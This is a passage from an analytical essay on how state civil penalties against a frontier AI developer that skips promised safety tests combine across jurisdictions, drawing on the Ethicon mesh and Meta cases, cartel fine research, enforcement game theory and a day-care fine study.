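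The state had to show that these communications were attributable to California. For printed brochures, its accountant estimated how many copies Ethicon's sales representatives had ordered and sent into the state. On appeal, Ethicon argued for counting one violation per day, which would have reduced the penalty to less than $10 million at the same rate per violation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the count should depend on the consumers a company advertised to, not on the number of communications.

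The California Court of Appeal accepted the judge's method because Ethicon had aimed its material at particular doctors and patients. An earlier California court had refused to count every copy of a newspaper that carried a false advertisement as a separate violation, since a single advertisement in the *Los Angeles Times* could have led to penalties of more than $2.5 billion. That court allowed at least one violation for each publication, and more for people who had read the advertisement or responded to it.

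The appeal reduced the total to about $302 million, which became final when the US Supreme Court declined to review the case, the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) reports in its *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*. NAAG lists the removed penalties as those for sales visits, sponsored meals and health fairs, where California had not proved what the salespeople said. The court found the remaining sum constitutional because the statutory maximum had given Ethicon fair notice, Ethicon's conduct had been willful and the harm severe, and $302 million was less than half of 1% of Johnson & Johnson's net worth. For that last comparison, the court used the whole company's wealth and did not try to isolate its business in California.

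New Mexico's case against Meta tied the number of violations to the state's residents. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had misled users about its platforms' dangers to children. The jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). They found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The state had sought about $2 billion, based on 208,000 monthly teenage users, according to the business news site Quartz.

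In August the judge also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, bringing the total to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). New Mexico's First Judicial District Court declined to ban encrypted messages on Facebook, partly because it had jurisdiction only over New Mexico accounts and encryption might benefit people elsewhere. It also reduced the fund because other social media companies shared responsibility for the harm. Meta has said it will appeal, PBS News reported, so higher courts may change the result. Although New Mexico has only about 0.6% of the US population, a jury that counted nobody outside the state reached a larger civil penalty than California's in the mesh case.

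### A developer that trains in California

Suppose the developer in the example trains its model in California, decides there to skip the promised tests, and sells the model in every state. California has the strongest claim to a large penalty because the breach took place there. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm* that each state alone decides how to punish a company that acts within its jurisdiction. A penalty based on the $200 million saving would take away the profit from a decision made in California. A penalty based on the full $600 million of harm would be harder to defend, because most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

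New York would have to base its penalty on the model's use in the state and on any false statements that reached New Yorkers. It could argue that only a penalty covering the developer's whole saving from skipping the tests would protect them. The developer would answer that the state may take only the profit from the New York market. No Supreme Court decision settles the question. The legislature could strengthen New York's position by requiring the tests for any model sold in the state, so that each sale of an untested model would be a violation there.

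None of this matters much at today's caps. California would need 800 violations of SB 53 to reach $800 million, which would be hard because most of that law's duties, such as publishing a framework, are owed once to the public at large and give no natural way to count violations by resident or message. The attorney general might instead sue over misleading safety claims under the laws used in the mesh case. At $2,500 per violation, the state would need 320,000 violations to reach the same total, or 160,000 communications if each broke both laws. The parties would then dispute whether a framework on a public website is more like Ethicon's brochures or the newspaper advertisement.

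The law therefore gives a state strong reason to count only its own share when it bases a penalty on harm, and much weaker reason when it bases one on gain. Even a state that counts only its own share of the harm does not have to lower its penalty because other states may add theirs. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court warned that punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit could lead to several punishments for the same conduct, but it did not require one state to subtract another's penalties. In the mesh case, the trial judge refused to order new warnings partly because a 42-state court order already required many of the same corrections. But none of the six statutory factors for setting the penalty concerned money that Johnson & Johnson had paid to other states.

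## What changes when several states penalise the same failure

A state that is free to ignore other governments' penalties still has to decide whether to do so. That decision is easiest to analyze if each state knows how large the other penalties will be and how likely each government is to collect them. States seldom know this much, but if they did, each could work out how much deterrence the others supplied and add only what was missing.

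### Adding the penalties together

A developer deciding whether to skip its tests cares about the total it expects to pay, regardless of which states collect it. Garoupa and Gomez-Pomar (2000), in *Punish Once or Punish Twice*, model an offender who faces two enforcers. A regulatory agency imposes a penalty f with probability p, and a court imposes a sanction s with probability q. A risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, breaks the rule if the gain is at least p × f + q × s. Each further enforcer adds another term. If one state has a 25% chance of collecting $800 million and another has a 10% chance of collecting $500 million, the developer expects to pay $200 million plus $50 million, or $250 million in total.

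The same calculation gives the penalty the last state needs. It is the developer's saving minus the other states' expected penalties, all divided by the last state's chance of success. Suppose the developer saves $200 million and nine states each have a 25% chance of collecting $40 million. Their expected penalties total $90 million, which leaves $110 million. A tenth state with the same chance of success would then need a penalty of $440 million, compared with $800 million if it acted alone.

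The expected total penalty is the same whether or not the states' investigations overlap. Suppose ten states each have a 25% chance of imposing an $800 million penalty. If all ten depend on the same whistleblower, they succeed or fail together, and the developer has a 25% chance of paying $8 billion. If each state investigates separately, the developer will most likely pay two or three of them and has about a 6% chance of paying none. The expected total is $2 billion in both cases. One state's discovery may help another state win, but the sum already includes this effect in the second state's chance of success.

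Overlap makes penalties a stronger deterrent for a developer that dislikes risk. It would fear a one-in-four chance of losing $8 billion more than a series of separate cases, which would almost certainly cost it something but rarely the full $8 billion. Overlap has the opposite effect on a developer that can't pay every penalty. The developer in the example has $15 billion and could pay all ten, but a company with $4 billion in assets could pay only five. If the cases all succeeded or all failed, that company would expect to lose $1 billion, a quarter of its assets. If they were separate, five or fewer would succeed about 98% of the time, so it would still expect to pay almost $2 billion.

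Legal costs also depend on how much the cases overlap. In *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, Polinsky (1979) counts avoiding duplicate investigations among the benefits of coordinated enforcement. Coordination also saves a company's lawyers from repeating work. If each case cost $20 million to defend, ten separate cases would cost $200 million, as much as the tests. A developer that had broken the rule would see that expense as part of its punishment, but a developer that had complied and won every case would also have to pay it.

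### The case for charging less

If ten states each impose the gain-based penalty of $800 million, the developer expects to pay $2 billion, which is ten times what it saved and more than three times the expected harm of $600 million. Each state's penalty would be right if that state acted alone, but the total is far above what any of them would have chosen for the whole country. Penalties of $80 million in each state would be enough to remove the developer's profit. If each state instead charged for the full national harm, at $2.4 billion, the total would be $24 billion, which is more than the developer owns.

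*Parallel enforcement of international cartels* (Huizing, 2021) makes a similar argument about companies that agree to fix prices across borders. Many countries cap a cartel fine at 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. A company that sells only in country A can therefore be fined up to 10%, while a company with the same sales and number of customers split between countries A and B can be fined up to 20%. Huizing sees no good reason for the difference. The state AI laws can have the same effect, because each new law raises a developer's maximum penalty even though skipping the tests is no more dangerous than before.

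Huizing argues that punishment should be no harsher than it needs to be, and that a heavy fine in one country already deters cartels that would also harm people in others. Huizing also argues from fairness, since a company may join a worldwide cartel through a single decision, and each country's fine partly punishes it for that decision. Judges who sentence someone for several crimes usually impose less than the sum of the separate sentences. In a cartel case about marine hoses, American prosecutors agreed to prison terms of 30, 24 and 20 months for three British nationals, but let them return to Britain for sentencing and deducted any time served there from the American terms. Huizing notes that companies, by contrast, usually receive no such reduction.

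The fairness argument fits frontier AI well. A developer decides once whether to test a model that it will sell everywhere, so if ten states penalised it for not testing, they would all be punishing the same decision.

If states do reduce their penalties, equal reductions may work poorly. In Garoupa and Gomez-Pomar's basic model, the offender's wealth limits the total penalty, and the best policy is to assign all of it to the enforcer more likely to impose it. Suppose California had a 40% chance of winning a case because the developer's staff and records were there, while a distant state had a 10% chance. Each $100 million of penalty would add $40 million to the developer's expected cost in California but only $10 million in the distant state, so the distant state would have more reason to reduce its penalty.

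### When too large a total does harm

As with a single penalty, an excessive total does little damage when the duty is clear and courts apply it correctly. But courts and attorneys general will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose each state has a 2% chance of penalizing a developer that ran every promised test before releasing a model. With one state, a compliant developer expects to lose $16 million per release. With ten, it expects to lose $160 million, almost as much as the tests cost. The developer would still run the tests, since skipping them would cost $2 billion in expected penalties. But it might cancel a release that would have earned it $100 million and benefited the public. It might also spend heavily on paperwork to protect itself, since halving the error rate would be worth $8 million to it with one state and $80 million with ten, even if the extra documents made nobody safer.

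Errors also weaken deterrence, because complying no longer removes the risk of a penalty. Running the tests now lowers that risk from 25% to 2%, a difference of 23 percentage points. Dividing the $200 million saving by 0.23 raises the gain-based penalty for a state acting alone from $800 million to about $870 million. Garoupa and Gomez-Pomar give the example of an agency that sanctions everyone, innocent or guilty, and deters nobody because obeying the rule brings no advantage. A court that convicts half of the guilty and none of the innocent would deter people.

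A state acting alone should therefore respond to errors by setting a larger penalty, while ten states acting together have more reason to share one penalty. If each of the ten charged $87 million, they would still remove the developer's profit, and a compliant developer's total expected loss would fall from $160 million to about $17 million. This reduction is the strongest practical reason for a discount, and it applies most to vaguely worded duties.

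The combined penalties can also lead a company to take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. Facing an expected penalty of $2 billion, the developer would pay up to that amount for tests that prevent $600 million of harm.

Even where the duty is clear, penalties from several states give a developer more reason to conceal a failure. If ten states enforce the rule, reducing the chance of a penalty from 25% to 20% saves the developer an expected $400 million, compared with $40 million if only one state does. If reporting an incident to one state led all ten to discover the skipped tests and made every penalty certain, the developer would expect to pay $8 billion, compared with $2 billion if it kept quiet. Leniency from one state would therefore do little to encourage reporting unless the others offered it too.

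### Charging only for harm to residents

The constitutional limits on punishing out-of-state harm encourage each state to charge only for harm to its own residents. The resulting penalty contains a large hidden discount, though it looks stand-alone because the state doesn't subtract anything for what others might do. A state with 12% of the population would charge for 12% of the harm, leaving 88% for other governments to cover.

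If the $600 million of harm is spread evenly across the US population and each state has a 25% chance of success, the totals are as follows. Population shares are rounded.

| States that act | Share of population | Combined penalties | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 12% | $288 million | $72 million |
| California, New York and Illinois | 22% | $528 million | $132 million |
| Every state | 100% | $2.4 billion | $600 million |

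If every state penalises the failure, the developer's expected penalties equal the harm. If only California does, the developer still gains $128 million by skipping the tests. If New York and Illinois do too, it still gains $68 million. To remove the gain, the states imposing penalties would need to hold at least a third of the country's population. Adding Texas, which has about 9%, to the other three would not reach that share.

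The rule's one advantage is that the penalties don't duplicate each other. California penalises harm to Californians and New York penalises harm to New Yorkers, so neither has a reason to reduce its penalty further because the other has acted. A state that limited its penalty to local harm and then subtracted other states' penalties would be discounting out-of-state harm twice.

Dividing a developer's gain among states by population works even less well, because the developer can't limit its tests to one state. If California took away only 12% of the $200 million saving, the expected penalty would be $24 million and the developer would keep the other $176 million.

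### What the current caps add up to

For a lapse that courts count as one violation, the combined penalties under current state laws are far from excessive. If all fifty states adopted Illinois's caps, the combined maximum would rise from $3 million to $50 million for a first violation, and from $7 million to $150 million for a later one. Even if every state were certain to collect the maximum for a later violation, the developer would still keep $50 million of its $200 million saving. If each state had a 25% chance of collecting it, the developer would expect to pay $37.5 million.

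How courts count violations could change this. If they found eight violations, as in the example of the four untested models, and applied the $3 million cap to every one after the first, fifty states could impose up to $1.1 billion in penalties. The expected cost would be $275 million, enough to deter the developer. If the higher cap applied only after an earlier judgment, the maximum would be $400 million and the expected cost $100 million, too little to deter it. The three existing laws would allow at most $52 million on the first reading, for an expected cost of $13 million.

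A fourth state could therefore subtract almost nothing from its own penalty. If it knew the other three would each seek $1 million for a first violation, with the same 25% chance of success, it could lower its gain-based penalty from $800 million to $797 million.

European fines are large enough to affect the penalty an American state needs. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a 25% chance of the €600 million maximum has an expected cost of €150 million. If we count a euro as a dollar, that would offset three quarters of the developer's saving. A state that took the European fine into account would need a penalty of only $200 million.

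Whether the state should count a European fine for skipping the same tests depends on what its own penalty is for. If the aim is to remove the developer's gain, the European fine already removes part of it, whoever receives the money. If the aim is to charge for harm to Americans, a fine for the risk to Europeans gives no reason for a reduction, because it covers a different loss. The US Department of Justice has made a similar distinction in cartel cases. According to Huizing, its policy allows a lower American penalty only when a foreign penalty has already taken account of harm to American consumers and businesses.

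Even a state concerned only with the gain should be careful about counting the full European maximum. Skipping a test that a developer promised under state law may not break European law, and the Commission may impose a fine far below the maximum. For a developer with a turnover of only €500 million, a 25% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of less than €4 million.

### How penalties for international cartels added up

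Governments have much more experience penalizing the same company for price-fixing. In *Global Enforcement Directed at International Cartels*, Connor (2016) counted three competition authorities that had successfully prosecuted an international cartel by 1990 and 75 by 2016. Over roughly the same period, worldwide fines on companies rose from less than $100 million a year to an average of $12 billion.

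To see how often authorities fined the same conduct, Huizing examined 41 cartels that affected most or all of the world market for a product. An average of 2.6 authorities fined each of the 25 cartels discovered earliest, up to about 2004. For the 16 discovered later, the average was 5.9, and the combined fine per cartel rose from $280 million to almost $1.8 billion. Twelve authorities fined makers of car parts, the most for any of the cartels.

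The number of authorities imposing fines is a poor guide to the size of the total. The US Department of Justice and the European Commission imposed more than 90% of the fines in Huizing's data, excluding the car parts cartel, for which the breakdown was incomplete. Connor estimates that US state attorneys general account for a little under 5% of total fines on international cartels.

Most authorities set their fines without considering those imposed elsewhere. They usually reason that each fine covers only the effects in its own territory, so the company isn't punished twice for the same harm. This is close to the local-harm rule for states, although most authorities start from a company's sales because harm is hard to measure. When the European Commission fined airlines for a worldwide air cargo cartel, it counted only half of their sales on routes between Europe and other regions, because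 part of the harm fell elsewhere.

Courts have occasionally gone further and reduced a fine because of penalties elsewhere. In 2012 a federal court in San Francisco fined the display-panel maker AU Optronics $500 million, half of what prosecutors had requested. One reason was that the company had paid fines elsewhere and would have to pay more. Australian courts have also treated foreign penalties as a reason for leniency. Huizing describes such cases as rare and argues that nobody is responsible for checking whether the total penalty has become too large.

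Research suggests that the combined penalties for cartels were usually too small. Connor and Lande (2019), in *Does Crime Pay?*, studied 75 cartels that had faced penalties in the United States. They added up the fines on companies and individuals, the settlements with victims and the prison terms, which they valued at $6 million a year. They then compared this total with the optimal penalty, calculated as the harm to American customers divided by the chance of detection and conviction, which they put at 25% to 30%. The combined penalties came to between 9% and 21% of the optimal amount, depending on the method. They were too low for 73 of the cartels, about right for one and possibly too high for another.

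The absence of foreign fines can't explain this shortfall, because the comparison covers only harm and penalties in the United States. Connor found similar ratios of penalties to damage in the European Union and its member countries. Adding more governments therefore did not push total penalties above total harm, since penalties in the largest markets did not cover the harm there.

The estimates of harm are open to dispute. Connor and Lande put the typical overcharge, the amount by which a cartel raises prices, at 23%. Haucap, Karacuka and Inke (2025), in *An empirical inquiry into cartel overcharges and cartel fines*, note that such data combine estimates from court rulings, historical studies and other sources of uneven reliability. They cite a reanalysis by Boyer and Kotchoni that corrected for bias and found about 16%. But even if the true harm were half of what Connor and Lande estimated,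 the penalties would still be only 18% to 42% of the optimal amount.

The 25% to 30% chance of detection is also a rough figure. Haucap and colleagues report another comparison that depends less on it, from a 2008 study by Bolotova and Connor. Fines and private compensation together averaged 18.9% of the sales that international cartels affected, while the average overcharge was 27.8%. On average, the penalties would not have removed the gain even if every cartel had been certain to pay them.

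Some evidence suggests that heavier fines helped. Haucap and colleagues report that overcharges in the EU seem to have fallen after the European Commission adopted tougher rules for calculating fines in 2006. They compare changes in the EU with changes elsewhere, which helps to separate the effect of the rules from worldwide trends, but other changes in Europe could also have contributed.

Overdeterrence is harder to measure because nobody records the worthwhile projects that companies abandon out of fear. Connor and Lande admit they can't determine the point at which cartel penalties would start to discourage useful cooperation. They see no reason to believe honest companies often give up joint ventures because someone might mistake them for price-fixing. Executives also know they must not agree on prices with competitors, whereas an AI developer may honestly disagree with a state about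 whether it followed its own framework.

The cartel evidence is therefore a poor guide to how often states would wrongly penalise careful AI developers. It is more useful as a warning that many penalties may still add up to a small total. Most cartel fines at least increase with the sales the cartel affected, but the state AI laws have fixed caps, so the total may grow more slowly than the profit from skipping a test.

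## What happens when states rely on one another

Suppose ten states each set a penalty of $80 million, one tenth of the $800 million a single state would need. If all ten act, the developer has nothing to gain by skipping its tests. If only three act, it expects to pay $60 million and still gains $140 million. Each state relies on the other nine for most of the deterrence but can't make them act.

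A state may fail to act because its legislature rejects the bill, a court suspends the law, or its attorney general prefers other cases. A legislature that foresees this could choose a penalty between $80 million and $800 million. The right amount depends on how likely the other states are to act and on what the developer knows when it decides whether to test.

### A discount that allows for absent states

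If one state is certain to act and each of nine others acts with participation probability r, an average of 1 + 9r states act. A state acts if it has a penalty in force and is willing to seek it. Each state that acts has only a probability p, 25% in the example, of discovering the lapse and winning. If they all charge the same penalty F, the developer expects to pay p × F × (1 + 9r). Setting this equal to the developer's gain G gives F = G/[p(1 + 9r)].

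If r is 0.5, an average of 5.5 states act and each needs a penalty of $145 million. If r is 0.2, the average falls to 2.8 and the penalty rises to $286 million.

A legislature can easily misjudge r. If it assumes 0.5 when the truth is 0.2, the states charge $145 million each and the developer expects to pay about $102 million, half of what it saves. If it assumes 0.2 when the truth is 0.5, the developer expects to pay $393 million, almost twice what it saves.

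### What the developer knows when it decides

The formula works if the developer has to decide whether to run the tests before it learns which states will act. It might face penalties from two states or nine, and the high total from nine makes up for the low total from two, so a developer that cares only about the average penalty runs the tests.

A developer that already knows which states will act can base its decision on that number instead of the average. With the penalty set at $145 million, each acting state adds about $36 million to the developer's expected penalty. Five states add up to $182 million, which still leaves a profit of $18 million from skipping tests, so at least five of the nine other states must join the first to deter it. If each of the nine independently has a one-in-two chance of acting, fewer than five will act half the time, and the developer can skip its tests in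 just those cases.

| Chance that each other state acts | Penalty in each state | Other states that must act | Chance that too few do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 million | 9 | 0% |
| 80% | $98 million | 8 | 56% |
| 50% | $145 million | 5 | 50% |
| 20% | $286 million | 2 | 44% |
| 0% | $800 million | 0 | 0% |

Deterrence is barely more likely to succeed when the other states are reliable. Even if each of them has an 80% chance of acting, the formula allows such a large discount on the penalty that deterrence fails more often than not.

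Real developers are somewhere between these two cases. They can read the statutes, so a company releasing a model in December 2026 knows that New York and Illinois can't penalize it yet, but it can't be sure whether an attorney general will investigate. It can also change its behavior with each new model as laws come and go. A state can therefore rely on the average when the doubt is about enforcement, but not when it is about whether other states will have a law.

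### Why states' choices move together

If the nine states really decided independently, a moderate margin would make failure unlikely. With r at 0.5, raising the penalty from $145 million to $200 million would cut the chance of failure from 50% to 9%, because only three of the nine would then need to add their own penalties. At $267 million, a third of the stand-alone penalty, only two would need to, and the chance of failure would be 2%.

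The margin helps much less if states act as a group. Suppose there is an equal chance that all nine other states act or that none do. Half the time, the first state is alone, and a $267 million penalty costs the developer only $67 million in expectation. The first state would then need a penalty of at least $800 million to deter the developer. If the nine instead split into groups of five and four, and each group independently has a 50% chance of acting, the $267 million penalty fails a quarter of the time, when neither group acts.

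Party loyalty is one reason to expect such groups. The law review article *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* describes "red-state" lawsuits against the Obama administration's health and immigration policies and "blue-state" lawsuits against the Trump administration's travel bans. Attorneys general also work across party lines, which can produce even larger groups. In September 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

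Federal pressure reaches every state at once. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order of December 11, directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband funding to states whose AI laws it considers onerous. It also told other agencies to consider attaching conditions to their grants. Those conditions could require a state without a conflicting law not to pass one, and a state with such a law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. A state's penalty could therefore stay on the books but go unenforced during that time.

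*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that states were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after the order. But if states resist the order for the same reason, such as public demand, their choices are still correlated. A legislature that treats them as nine independent choices will underestimate the chance that no other state acts.

Federal law could preempt, or displace, state AI laws. A House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them. Such a law could remove the first state's penalty along with every other state's, and a larger penalty doesn't help a state that is barred from collecting it. A larger penalty is justified by the risk that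 other states drop out while this one can still act. In the formula, r should therefore be the chance that another state acts, given that this state's own law has survived.

Many of the events that could change what several states do at once are also public. A developer would read about a new grant condition or a court ruling before its next release, so it would often know when most states had dropped out.

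### Waiting for another state to enforce

Enforcement also costs money, and the state that pays for it protects people everywhere. Suppose ten states each have 3% of the country's population, so each avoids $18 million of expected harm if the developer runs its tests. A state must spend $10 million per release on investigators and lawyers to have a 25% chance of proving a lapse. This example ignores, for now, any money the state collects.

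If every state has an $800 million penalty, one enforcing state is enough. A state that expects no other state to enforce will do so itself, because it spends $10 million to avoid $18 million of harm. But if another state enforces, the first state gets the same protection for free. This is a free-rider game, in which each state hopes another will pay and all may wait too long. If enforcement cost $25 million, no state of this size would find it worthwhile, even though the ten states together would avoid $180 million of harm. California, with 12% of the population, would still enforce because it would avoid $72 million of harm.

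With penalties of $80 million, all ten states have to enforce to keep the developer testing. A state that drops out saves $10 million but suffers $18 million of expected harm because the developer stops testing, so no state gains by free-riding on the other nine. But a state that expects even one other to drop out would waste its money by enforcing, so each state has to trust the rest. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which every state enforces and one in which none does.

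| Penalty in each state | Enforcing states needed | When enforcement pays for one state |
|---|---|---|
| $800 million | 1 | When no other state enforces |
| $145 million | 6 | When exactly five others enforce |
| $80 million | 10 | When all nine others enforce |

If the states decide independently, each must be about 94% sure that each of the other nine will enforce before enforcement is worth its cost. At 90%, the chance that all nine enforce is only 39%. A state's enforcement would then prevent an average of $7 million of harm but cost $10 million, so the state would stay out. A deep discount therefore removes the temptation to free-ride but creates a risk that ten willing states all give up because they doubt one another.

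States show signs of both patterns. *Do states free ride in antitrust enforcement?* (Feinberg and Husted, 2011) studied competition cases with effects in several states, and counted a state as free-riding if it joined a case without leading it. In Feinberg and Husted's 2013 results, smaller states did this more often, and it was more common when many states or a federal agency took part. This is a mild form of free-riding, since a state that joins without leading leaves most of the work to others but can still add its own penalty to the total.

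The lawsuits that states brought against tobacco companies in the 1990s look more like an assurance game. *Stag Hunting with the State AG* (Schmeling, 2003) takes its title from the standard example, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each could catch a hare alone. According to *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010), the first states had poor prospects because they needed to prove the same wrongdoing that individual smokers had failed to prove for decades. Most other states joined anyway. Each could see who had already sued before deciding to sue, which made trust easier. The states were also trying to recover their own medical spending, so they had more to gain than they would from an AI penalty capped at $1 million.

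In *Interstate Cooperation*, an older study, Zimmerman found that attorneys general dealt with one another in ways that fit models of cooperation and of states copying one another's innovations. He found no evidence for a competitive model. Attorneys general may therefore be better at building trust than the game alone suggests, but they can't enforce penalties that their legislatures never passed.

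### Money, elections and the fear of losing developers

Penalty revenue gives states a reason to enforce even when they expect too few other states to join them. If the developer skips its tests, a state with an $80 million penalty and a 25% chance of winning expects to collect $20 million, twice the cost of enforcement. If all ten states enforce for the money, they deter the developer and collect nothing. A $1 million penalty doesn't give states this reason to enforce, because the expected revenue is far less than the cost of the case.

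Revenue seems to influence attorneys general in practice. Provost (2014) argues in *Antitrust Law and Distributive Politics in the American States* that those from conservative states temporarily set their principles aside to claim a share when a large, wealthy defendant is likely to yield a reward. Frontier developers fit that description, so states may choose cases by how much the company can pay instead of how dangerous its conduct was.

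Elections have a similar effect. Provost (2003), in *State Attorneys General, Entrepreneurship, and Consumer Protection in the New Federalism*, notes that 43 states elect their attorney general and that the office is often a springboard to a higher one. A case against a famous AI company could make an attorney general's career even if the penalty was too small to deter anyone. But voters may not reward every kind of enforcement. In a model by Langlais and Obidzinski (2015), in *Public law enforcers and political competition*, electoral competition leads governments to spend too little on some smaller offenses and too much on some larger ones. An attorney general who followed this pattern would pursue a dramatic loss of control and neglect a skipped test that had hurt nobody, even though penalizing the skipped test can still prevent a disaster.

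Competition between governments can make enforcement too strong or too weak, depending on what happens to the harm when an offender moves. In *Can the decentralization of law enforcement constrain socially optimal sanction levels?*, Friehe and Miceli (2014) model two towns at opposite ends of a line, with potential offenders living between them. A central government sets the fine, and each town decides how hard to look for offenders. When one town looks harder, some offenders go to the other, taking the harm with them. Neither town counts the damage it causes the other, so both spend too much on enforcement. In the paper's numerical example, total welfare is -3.7 when one authority controls everything. When the towns choose their own enforcement, welfare is -6.96 under the highest possible fine and -3.775 under a fine close to zero. The low fine produces a better result because it gives the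 towns less reason to compete.

Frontier AI reverses two of that model's assumptions. The towns want offenders to leave, but a state wants to keep a developer's jobs and tax payments. If the developer moves its offices from California to Texas, Californians can also still use its AI and remain exposed to the risk. A state that fears losing a developer will therefore tend to enforce too little. That fear should matter most in the state where the developer has its offices, because a developer based in California could escape New York's penalties only by giving up its New York customers.

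*Transnational crimes* models criminals who work with partners across borders, which is closer to the AI case. It finds that national enforcement agencies receive too little money. Governments may even refuse to share intelligence because they fear taking on more of the work. Harmonizing criminal sanctions may not be enough to solve these problems. Ten states with identical AI penalties could have the same problems if nobody paid for investigators.

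### The case for charging as if alone

A state that sets an $800 million penalty removes the developer's gain whether or not any other state acts. It doesn't need to estimate r, guess whether other states will act as a group, or trust another attorney general's promise. The benefit is largest when the developer knows which other states will act. In the example, the $145 million penalty then fails half the time. Each failure allows $600 million of expected harm and saves $200 million, for a net loss of $400 million. The discount costs society an average of $200 million per release.

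Governments can also correct a total penalty that is too high more easily than one that is too low. An attorney general can ask for less, a judge can impose less than the maximum, and the parties can settle. But a court can't exceed the cap. A later legislature could raise the cap, but that wouldn't undo a catastrophe.

But later reductions must not be too generous. A developer that expects a judge to cut every $800 million penalty to $80 million will treat it as an $80 million penalty from the start. Reductions preserve deterrence only if they depend on what other states have imposed, so that the total never falls below $800 million.

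They also can't help when a developer cancels a release because it fears a wrongful penalty, since it won't go to court over a release it canceled. Suppose, as before, that each acting state has a 2% chance of penalizing a developer that ran every test. With an average of 5.5 states acting, stand-alone penalties cost that developer an expected $88 million per release, compared with $16 million at the discounted rate. Stand-alone penalties might therefore lead it to cancel any release that would have earned it an amount between those two figures. If this happened to one release in ten, and each canceled release would have brought the public $2 billion in net benefits, the loss would average $200 million per release, as much as the discount costs.

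Few frontier releases are likely to be worth billions to the public but less than $88 million to the company. Some might be, though, and losing a medical model of this kind could lead to deaths. The danger would be greater if mistakes were more common than 2%, as they could be when a duty is vague. For a clear duty, such as publishing a framework or running a named test, the case for the stand-alone penalty is stronger.

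An attorney general may also hesitate to seek a large penalty. A state with a $10 million budget might accept a small settlement from a developer with $800 million at stake, or not sue at all. Friehe and Miceli cite a 1991 argument by James Andreoni that judges and juries demand stronger evidence as the penalty grows, so a larger penalty can deter less. If this lowered the chance of a penalty from 25% to 20%, the state would need a penalty of $1 billion instead of $800 million. Yet a state acting alone would still deter more with $800 million than with $145 million unless the chance fell below about 4.5%. The problem is also smaller when the statute sets only a maximum, as the three AI laws do, because a doubtful judge can impose a smaller penalty instead of finding for the company.

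Passing the law may be harder than enforcing it. Levy reports that governors vetoed or otherwise derailed earlier AI bills they considered too onerous for the industry. A legislature that insists on $800 million could end up with no penalty, which is worse than $145 million. If it accepts the lower figure for that reason, it should recognize that it made a concession to pass the bill, and not assume that other states will make up the difference.

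## Evidence that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business

Critics of corporate fines doubt that a small penalty is better than none, because they think companies budget for small fines and carry on as before. Becker's model predicts the same result whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. A legislature that accepts a low penalty to get its bill passed assumes instead that even a small penalty helps.

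A company may keep breaking a rule despite the threat of a fine because the fine is too small, because it expects to escape the fine, or because the people who broke the rule won't be the ones who pay. A larger fine solves the first problem, but it helps less when companies expect to escape notice, and it may not help at all when shareholders pay and executives keep their bonuses.

### A fine that made parents later

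The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at four o'clock, but parents often came late and a teacher had to stay with their children. Researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, and then six randomly chosen centers began charging 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were ten or more minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The other four centers charged nothing for lateness.

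The six centers each averaged 8 late pick-ups a week before the fine, 16 while it was in force, and 19 in the four weeks after they dropped it. At the centers that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to 9 to 8 over the same three periods.

Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine changed what parents believed would happen if they were late. The parents' contract gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it, so a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Once the centers announced a fine, parents concluded that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed it after the fine ended. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, which describes a later attempt to replicate the study, emphasizes a different explanation, that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy and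 made them feel less obliged to her to be on time.

The study was small and covered one part of one city. It recorded only weekly totals for each center, so it can't show whether a few parents came late more often or more parents came late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) set out to correct this in a follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*. The fine was also low compared with the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking and the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a very large one would have stopped parents from coming late.

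Companies differ from these parents. Unlike a parent, who faces the teacher who had to wait, a board of directors may never meet anyone its decision puts at risk. The centers also noticed every late parent, whereas a state may never discover that a developer skipped its tests. The explanation about information applies better to companies. A developer's lawyers can read that the maximum is $1 million per violation, and they may then treat a risk they once found hard to judge as a manageable expense. But the developer would still have to consider lawsuits, other laws and its customers' reactions, so it can't learn the worst that could happen from a low cap, as parents seemingly could from the day-care fine.

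### DuPont's decision to keep polluting

The strongest evidence that a large company could profit from breaking its obligations comes from the chemical manufacturer DuPont. From 1951 to 2013, it released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, into the air, ground and water around its West Virginia plant. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's choices from thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits.

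By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. Employees then quietly collected tap water near its plant and found the chemical in it. Executives considered three options: stop using PFOA, install an incinerator to reduce the pollution, or continue without one. They kept using PFOA without an incinerator and then doubled production.

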